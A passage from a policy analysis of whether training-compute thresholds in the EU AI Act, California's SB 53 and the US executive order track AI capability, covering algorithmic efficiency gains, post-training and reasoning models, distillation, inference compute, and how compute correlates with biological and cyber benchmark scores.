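In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, removed modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to perform as well. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together cut it by less than tenfold at this scale. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens still left the total reduction below a hundredfold.

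The missing gains seem to depend on the scale of training. When the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolating the trend to about 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla study's rebalancing of parameters and data account for 88 percent of that gain. A developer working with 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold over a decade.

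This weakens the case for projecting the historical rate forward from 2023, because the leading models were already transformers by then and the gain from switching to them can't be repeated. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline matters by projecting the efficiency of a series of growing mixture-of-experts models. It rises by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

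They have little evidence at large scales, though. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure requires extending the LSTM trend by about five orders of magnitude. Other comparisons show continued progress among transformers. Epoch AI's review notes that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 did with the same training compute, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The models Mertens and colleagues studied also improved, and all of them came out long after the switch to transformers.

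Better data probably explains much of this recent progress, as Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 operations, the newest data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. Recipe and data together improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, which halves the compute needed every 18 months. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is slower than other estimates, including that their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text.

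The source of the gains matters to regulators because an innovation that works only at large scale mostly helps companies already above the threshold, while a better public dataset helps anyone who downloads it. Developers can also choose data to target a subject, so efficiency may improve faster for one ability than for another. Mertens and colleagues found shared progress of 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro. None of these studies gives separate rates for biological or cyber abilities, the rates legislators would most want to know.

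### How fast a fixed threshold decays

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since October 2023, a model trained today with 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26 operations, and should be about as capable as a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

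The decay of a fixed threshold follows from the same idea. If the compute needed halves every h months, then after t months it is:

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute a capability needs halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months (3.32 halvings). A capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the American executive order introduced that figure, would then need 10^25 by early 2026. With a halving every 16 months, the same fall would take about 53 months, until spring 2028. The table applies five central estimates to the same capability.

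| Estimate | Halving time | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small language models | 18 months | 61 months | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 16 months | 53 months | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | 8 months | 27 months | 4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 15 months | 4 × 10^23 |
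| Epoch AI's review, including post-training | 3.6 months | 12 months | 8 × 10^22 |

Estimates of the compute needed differ by a factor of 300. If algorithms improve at the slowest estimated rate, the ability still takes more than twice the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, but at the fastest rate it takes less than even the 10^23 the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The fastest rate, tenfold a year, is only Anson Ho's best guess, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

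The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves smoothly and equally at every scale, and work by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. Still, by every central estimate in the table, the compute needed has fallen at least fourfold in the three years since the order.

### Why new abilities still appear first in large models

Defenders of compute thresholds can grant this but point out that the largest developers use the better algorithms too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising efficiency. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while a performance effect lets each developer achieve better performance with the same budget.

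Suppose three developers train with 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 operations, and a new ability takes 10^26. The largest developer has it immediately. If better algorithms halve the compute it needs every eight months, the second developer gets it after 27 months and the third after 53. By then, the largest developer can achieve with 10^26 operations what would have taken 10^28 at the start, so it has probably found abilities that the other two lack. A threshold that covers only the largest developer would therefore include the first model with each ability but not the later models from smaller developers.

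Falling chip prices speed up the spread of AI capabilities. Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. Together with an eight-month halving in the compute a given ability needs, this would halve the ability's cost every six months. But leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and publish less about their methods, which widens their lead.

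The data from Mertens and colleagues broadly fit this account. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, while the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers in little more than two years. The frontier figure may be too high because of the models compared. The comparison starts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although the larger GPT-4 was already available, and ends with GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published.

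Large developers usually reach a capability first, but there are exceptions. Some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised models, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that training the protein-structure program AlphaFold took only 10^20 operations. Leaders also lose their advantage on tasks with a performance ceiling, where improvement beyond a certain level brings no further benefit. An ability can also spread without anyone retraining a model if the developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them.

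### What DeepSeek's models showed

Two Chinese models brought the argument to wide public attention. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, in January 2025. Anyone could download R1, and it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, which had appeared only months earlier. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and critics of chip export controls and compute thresholds took the models as evidence that vast amounts of compute no longer mattered.

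Much of the excitement was about a training cost of less than $6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculated that figure by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It covers the final training of V3. It excludes earlier research and experiments, as the report said, and the extra training that produced R1. Comparing it with the $100 million or more that Sam Altman gave for GPT-4 is misleading, because the two figures may not cover the same things.

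Training compute is a fairer basis for comparison. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the American threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used 3.3 × 10^24, about a sixth as much as GPT-4. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it should also fall to about a sixth over that period. V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, so the true rate was probably somewhat faster, but V3 was still broadly in line with the trend.

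The wider gap in compute between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, released only five months earlier, mostly reflects variation in efficiency between models of the same period. DeepSeek also doesn't stand out in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, where its compute efficiency is 2.3 times that of small developers and Microsoft's is about 60 times.

DeepSeek showed that a company could train a model close to the frontier with a third of the compute that triggers Europe's presumption of systemic risk. If that threshold had halved every eight months since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, it would have been about 3.4 × 10^24 floating-point operations when DeepSeek released V3. V3's own total was so close to this figure that whether it exceeded the threshold would have depended on how the compute was counted.

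But DeepSeek was catching up with abilities larger developers had already reached, as Pilz and colleagues would have predicted. The short gap between o1 and R1 is harder to explain by gradual progress in the main training run, and Epoch AI's review suggests distillation may have helped. V3 therefore shows that a very capable model can fall below the threshold, but it does not establish that the model was dangerous.

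### Fixed, falling and rising thresholds

A legislature could leave its compute threshold unchanged, lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it as the largest models grow. The table compares these options from a starting threshold of 10^26 in October 2023, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. The rising threshold increases fourfold a year, on the assumption that the largest training runs kept growing at the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024.

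| Threshold | Level in December 2026 | Effective compute at the threshold, in October 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Falling with efficiency | 4 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Rising with the frontier | 7 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^29 |

A model just below the fixed threshold is now far more capable than one just below it in 2023, so more capable models now escape scrutiny under the law. The law also covers more developers who are far from the frontier. The assumed growth rate may be too high for recent years, since according to Epoch AI's review, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, the rising threshold would have risen less.

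Which drift matters depends on what makes a capability dangerous. Some dangers, such as help with biological weapons, are absolute, meaning they remain even when stronger models exist. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. For dangers like these, the compute threshold should fall as algorithms become more efficient, because the same ability deserves the same scrutiny whenever and wherever it appears.

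Other dangers depend on what defenders have. A model that finds software flaws is less of a threat once defenders have used a stronger one to repair those flaws. For these dangers, a threshold that rises with the frontier makes sense because it concentrates scrutiny on abilities that nobody has yet prepared for, but it relies on defenders making good use of their lead. They would lose that lead immediately if the leading developer published its model's parameters. Otherwise, if the compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, they would have 27 months before a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute caught up, or only a year if the fastest estimate, a tenfold annual gain, is right.

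Since the laws cover both kinds of danger, no single threshold suits both. A rising threshold could trigger early testing of the newest models, while a separate, falling one could cover abilities that remain dangerous after they spread. The falling threshold would be harder to run because regulators would have to choose its rate from estimates that diverge by a factor of 300 over three years. If they halved it every eight months, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^24 operations by spring 2028 and apply to many developers that the current American laws were written to exempt.

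Such a threshold would eventually cover more developers than any regulator could supervise. For abilities that favour attackers, Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling the other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. Those controls work regardless of how much compute went into the model.

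## Capability gained outside the main training run

In a 2025 article written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argues that updating regulatory thresholds from time to time probably won't be enough, because developers now build much of a model's ability outside the main training run. It grants that updates could deal with better algorithms for the main run if those were the only problem. The main run, called pretraining, teaches a model to predict text. When the European Union drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, so counting pretraining compute was nearly the same as counting all of it.

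Post-training, the training that follows the main run, has grown a great deal. Developers can also improve a finished model without more training by giving it tools or letting it work longer on each answer.

### Cheap improvements to a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic estimate of the size of such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They examined fourteen examples. Some used fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, carefully chosen set of data. Others gave the model a tool such as a calculator, reworded the request, or had the model produce many answers and picked the best. A few used scaffolding, a program that calls the model repeatedly, stores its notes and passes parts of a task to other copies of it.

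These techniques help with different tasks, so the researchers converted every gain into training compute. Take a model trained with C operations and measure its score. Add the technique and measure the new, higher score. Then estimate C′, the training compute the model would have needed to reach that higher score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is:

gain = C′ / C

In one case, a new way of checking solutions to mathematics problems raised a model's score by 8 percentage points. Under the old method, a model with about 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher than the first model. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the new method raised the score as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

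Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, from which they could usually estimate only a minimum gain. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
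|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding with a search over possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on well-prepared scientific papers | Over 67 on mathematics, about 5 on general science | 10% | Same |
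| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Same |

Most of the techniques improved capability more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved it more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training.

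The largest gains are the least believable. The figure of 3,900 comes from asking people which answers they preferred, which is what that training had optimised. A very high gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on that test. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size. The researchers got much lower figures from another set of models. They also suspected that several techniques combined would gain less than the product of their separate gains.

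Many of the gains are narrow as well. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that fine-tuning must use 14.4 percent of the original training compute before it produces a statistically significant improvement in general performance, of about 2 percent. This gives little reassurance, because the laws are concerned with dangerous capabilities, which are usually narrow too. Davidson and colleagues describe a system that connected GPT-4 to web search, hardware manuals and laboratory robots, and could plan and carry out the synthesis of several chemicals. No amount of pretraining would let a language model do this without the equipment, so a compute-equivalent gain has no meaning here.

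Scaffolding can also combine models that are individually unremarkable. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system in which six openly available models read and improved on one another's answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of conversational answers, although each had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It isn't clear how the training compute of such a combination would be calculated under the law.

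### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning has since become the most important form of post-training. The model writes out its reasoning as it works on a problem, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful reasoning more likely. The model learns to break problems into steps and detect its own mistakes, which lets it benefit from much longer reasoning.

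OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model of this kind, in September 2024. It scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from, scored 48 percent. On hard school mathematics, o1 scored 95 percent and GPT-4o scored 50 percent. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

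Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure used by Davidson and colleagues to this step. The gain was about 9-fold for o1 on GPQA Diamond and around 10-fold across the models and tests examined, with a range of 1 to 100. The range is wide because there were few models to compare and outsiders had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers.

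The amount of compute behind these gains varies widely. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the reinforcement learning stage took roughly 6 × 10^23 operations for DeepSeek-R1, about 20 percent of the pretraining compute of its base model, V3. The same stage took 1.5 × 10^23 operations for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, or 0.4 percent, and under 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, less than 0.01 percent. The two smaller figures are a little misleading, because Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other companies' models.

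Compute for reasoning training also grew fast. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that it generally grew tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. A stage that starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months catches up in about eight months. In July 2025 xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining. Once the two are equal, reasoning compute can't grow much faster than a company's whole training budget, and Epoch AI expected its growth to slow to about fourfold a year.

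### Why the sum became a worse guide

Epoch AI objects to adding reasoning compute to pretraining compute and comparing the total with the threshold. The sum treats the two as interchangeable, but according to Epoch AI, an operation used for reasoning has recently improved ability far more than one used for pretraining.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the problem with rough figures. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, new reasoning methods could produce a model that performs equally well with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, and a threshold set between those totals would cover only the more expensive model.

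Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about a hundred times as much compute as its predecessor, and another such step would have required 10^27 operations for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 instead used less compute than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many tasks such as coding and search.

OpenAI could presumably have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But Epoch AI argues that scaling them up takes a large supply of good problems and many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a bigger model. OpenAI was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figures, but it fits a wider pattern. In the two and a half years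 after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, they used less than 6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It forecast that OpenAI would use much more compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-5, and probably more than for GPT-4.5, because reasoning training would by then be too large a part of the budget to expand cheaply. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026) reported a similar expectation in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, writing in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 operations within months.

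If that is right, the sum of pretraining and reasoning compute may regain some of its value as a proxy. Parameter counts ranked models fairly well while everyone trained on 300 billion tokens, and the sum could do the same if companies settled on similar proportions of the two. It ranks models poorly while those proportions are changing, or when developers' methods differ greatly.

### More computing for each answer

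Reasoning training also made it worthwhile to use more inference compute, the computation a finished model performs when it answers. A developer can let the model reason longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

Both methods can replace a large amount of training. Davidson and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind. A version with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand, even though the larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and programming, they think the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but only with 100,000 to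 a million times as much inference compute.

At those rates, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with 10^26, but only on problems where there is a way to pick the good answers out of a million attempts. Programs can be run against tests, but a model proposing a laboratory procedure usually has no quick way to learn which of its proposals works.

Researchers disagree about how much of reasoning models' success comes from training and how much from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning and found a roughly even split. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers, with one early model writing about 30 times as much as before. Ord also compared the slopes of OpenAI's published charts and found that raising a mathematics competition score from 20 to 80 percent typically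 took 100 times as much inference compute, while the same rise through training took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could afford this only because the reinforcement learning stage began so small. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. Ord therefore expected in October 2025 that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that further progress of this kind would have to come from compute used at inference. His ratios are rough, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from some of the charts, and they assume that training methods stay the same. If he is even partly right, a growing share of ability depends on compute that training thresholds don't measure.

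### Learning from other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Ordinary pretraining shows a model only which word came next, while a teacher can supply the probability it assigned to every possible next word, which gives the student much more information from each example. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute.

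A student model can also learn from the teacher's finished answers, which is easier for outsiders because they can query the teacher without seeing its internal probabilities. Microsoft fine-tuned Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, although ChatGPT had probably used about ten times the compute. For phi-4, another Microsoft model, generating training text with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

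Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer can't use distillation to improve the largest models, because it needs a stronger teacher. Distillation mainly spreads abilities that a bigger model already has. A threshold might therefore still catch the first model with a dangerous ability but miss the models distilled from it, much as it misses smaller developers who catch up through better algorithms. Distillation is faster, though, since a distilled model can follow its teacher in months or less.

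Developers can also save compute by building on an existing model in other ways. They can add layers to a trained model and continue training, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch. They can also average the parameters of several related models. Model lineages have become complicated. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 partly on the output of an early R1 built on V2.5, and then built the released R1 on V3.

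### What each law counts

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reads the threshold as covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's definition doesn't mention teacher models, synthetic data or inference.

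It leaves an odd gap for companies that modify someone else's model. The base model's compute seems to count towards whether the result is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach 10^26. On a plain reading, a company could fine-tune an open-weight model that was already above that threshold, greatly improve it, and have no obligations as a frontier developer.

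Under the European Commission's broader principle, providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Commission treats everything a provider does after pretraining begins as work on the same model, even after release, so later updates can push a model over the threshold. The provider must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and to train any existing parameters it merges or builds on.

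The exceptions are large, however. Besides the teacher's training and failed experiments, providers can leave out reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning and strongly affect how much it learns. They can also leave out synthetic data that anyone can download, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from other public text. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, and GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training took less.

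The following example uses invented figures for a model that its developer trains partly on private text written by a larger teacher.

| Use of compute | Operations | European guidelines | California's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | Counted | Counted |
| Writing private synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 | Counted | Not mentioned |
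| Training a reward model | 1 × 10^24 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users for a year | 5 × 10^25 | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Under the European guidelines the total is 1.1 × 10^25, just above the threshold for systemic risk. If Europe used California's wording and courts read it narrowly, the total would be 8 × 10^24, below the threshold. Publishing the synthetic data would also bring the total below the threshold, without changing the model. Adding the reward model and the teacher would raise it to 5.2 × 10^25, more than five times the threshold. Because the European guidelines permit a 30 percent error, the developer could also honestly estimate the total at 8.5 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold.

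Whether anyone must notify the Commission can also depend on who does the training. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and later adds 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. Its total is 1.05 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission. If a different company does the same reinforcement learning, it uses less than a third of the original compute. By the Commission's usual test, that company isn't the provider of a new model, so neither company has to notify the Commission.

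The Commission set the one-third threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model, and because it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that most developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive burdens. But the one-third threshold is very high for large models. A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold.

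Nvidia made Llama-Nemotron Ultra from that Llama model. Its reinforcement learning stage used about one eightieth of the compute that the one-third rule allows, and the resulting model was comparable to o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, raises the same objection from experience, reporting fine-tuning projects that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the Commission would have to learn of the change, and the modifier has no duty to report it.

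### Proposed repairs

Counting every stage of training would close the easiest loopholes. When the US executive order was still in force, Pistillo and Villalobos thought it unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute. That threshold would have missed the reasoning training behind Llama-Nemotron Ultra and probably o1. California's law avoids this problem because it sets no minimum for the fine-tuning it counts.

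Even a complete count of compute would add together operations that contribute very different amounts to capability. A regulator could give reasoning compute more weight, say ten times that of pretraining, but the right weight would depend on the task and the model, and it would fall as the reasoning stage grew and its returns diminished. Epoch AI wants more research on better measures and admits that researchers don't yet understand how each training stage contributes to capability, let alone how the stages interact.

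Counting the teacher's compute would deal with distillation more directly. It would stop a company from training a teacher with more than 10^25 operations, keeping it out of Europe, and selling only a student that falls below the threshold. Harned describes this possibility and adds that Europe could still classify the student by its capabilities. But if all the teacher's compute counted, every student of a large teacher would be above the threshold, including tiny models for summarising email. The student's developer may also not know how much compute another company's teacher used, or even that text collected from the web came from a model.

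As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that reusing a model saves up to a factor of ten and adjusting the student's total accordingly. This needs no information about the teacher and would catch the model in the example above. But the factor is still a guess about an average. DistilBERT's 3 percent implies a saving of more than 30-fold, while the adjustment would overstate the total for a student that learned little from its teacher.

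The third proposal is to take account of inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would include it when calculating whether a model crosses the threshold, using exchange rates like those above. But developers can't know before release how long customers will run a model, and with an open-weight model they may never find out. Regulators could instead track who has enough inference capacity to run a capable model for a long time or in many copies at once.

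Inference capacity reflects a model's popularity as much as its danger, though, and a single misuse needs very little of it. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for each token it produces. A thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, would take 7.4 × 10^17 operations, or about 40 minutes on one A100 chip at its peak speed. The model needs several chips just to hold its parameters, but anyone can rent those for an afternoon. Monitoring inference capacity might reveal a company running a hundred thousand autonomous agents, but not one person using a downloaded model to look for a way into a hospital's network.

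## Whether training compute predicts biological and cyber danger

Most of the evidence that training compute tracks ability comes from general tests, such as exams and coding problems. Compute thresholds also rely on the assumption that models that do well on those tests are most able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Few researchers have tested that assumption directly, and their results depend a good deal on which dangerous ability they measured.

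### Hazardous knowledge

The best-known test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Experts wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Publishing questions about real weapons would be dangerous, so the experts asked about precursors, components and related topics, and removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. A model that knows this material probably also knows some of what they left out.

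*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared WMDP scores with general ability in 26 chat models, and with training compute in the 21 that had compute figures. It measured general ability as the single component that explained most of the differences between the models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks. The comparisons used rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

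| WMDP subject | Correlation with general ability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

The paper prints these figures as negative numbers because it counts a model's lack of knowledge about weapons as safety. The figures are the best evidence that compute predicts something close to danger. But the models ranged in size from half a billion parameters to 70 billion and more. Training Llama 3 70B, one of the most capable, took about 6 × 10^24 operations by the shortcut formula, below both the European and American thresholds.

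A correlation across such a wide range says little about models of similar size. If the spread of compute shrinks to a fraction u of the original spread and nothing else changes, a linear correlation r becomes:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

When r is 0.911, cutting the spread to three tenths of its original size lowers the correlation to about 0.55, and cutting it to one tenth lowers it to about 0.22. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the correlation is also weaker among recent models. Epoch AI gives a compute estimate and a score on its general capability index for twelve models released between February 2025 and January 2026. The rank correlation between the two is only about 0.34, although some compute estimates are very rough.

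Newer WMDP results are also close together. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, 86.3 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 83.2 for Qwen3-Coder and 78.1 for CWM, each with an error of about two points. Maverick and CWM both come from Meta, and the shortcut formula puts the training compute of each between 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 operations. CWM is a coding model, so its lower score probably reflects its training data.

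A model that knows the answers may still be unable to help with an attack. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that a high score on the chemistry questions does not demonstrate an operational weapons capability, because the test doesn't show whether a model can use its knowledge in a multi-step task. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 models and found a correlation of 0.47 between their hazardous knowledge and the severity of the harm in their answers. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.22 to 0.85, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

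*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) comes closer to measuring a dangerous ability. It had 32 language models write biological sequences and used computational filters to estimate what share would have a hazardous function. That share had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a model wrote valid sequences, and almost none with how often it refused. Some of the 0.82 correlation probably arises because a sequence presumably has to be valid to pass the later filters. The study didn't test compute as a predictor, but gpt-oss-120b had one of the two highest rates for any kind of toxin, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the European threshold.

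### Cyber skill

Cyber ability is easier to test realistically, and models with similar general scores can differ widely in it. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with several closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners that April.

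| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| School mathematics competition | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The two models would seem about equally dangerous if judged only by their science and mathematics scores, partly because both have nearly reached the top of those tests. The harder programming test separates them, so general ability may still predict cyber skill if the general test is difficult enough and resembles the dangerous task.

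Cyber skill consists of several abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. It couldn't tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also sharply increased their spending on the search. Anthropic was most worried about exploits. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call the model's ability a "step-change" and cite it as a main reason for the restricted release.

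Such an ability can improve quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and reported that it scored 54.4 percent on the browser test, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent. The two testers may have used different set-ups, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Z.ai said the new cyber abilities emerged during post-training, the stage where compute has been the poorest guide to ability.

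### Counting misses and false alarms

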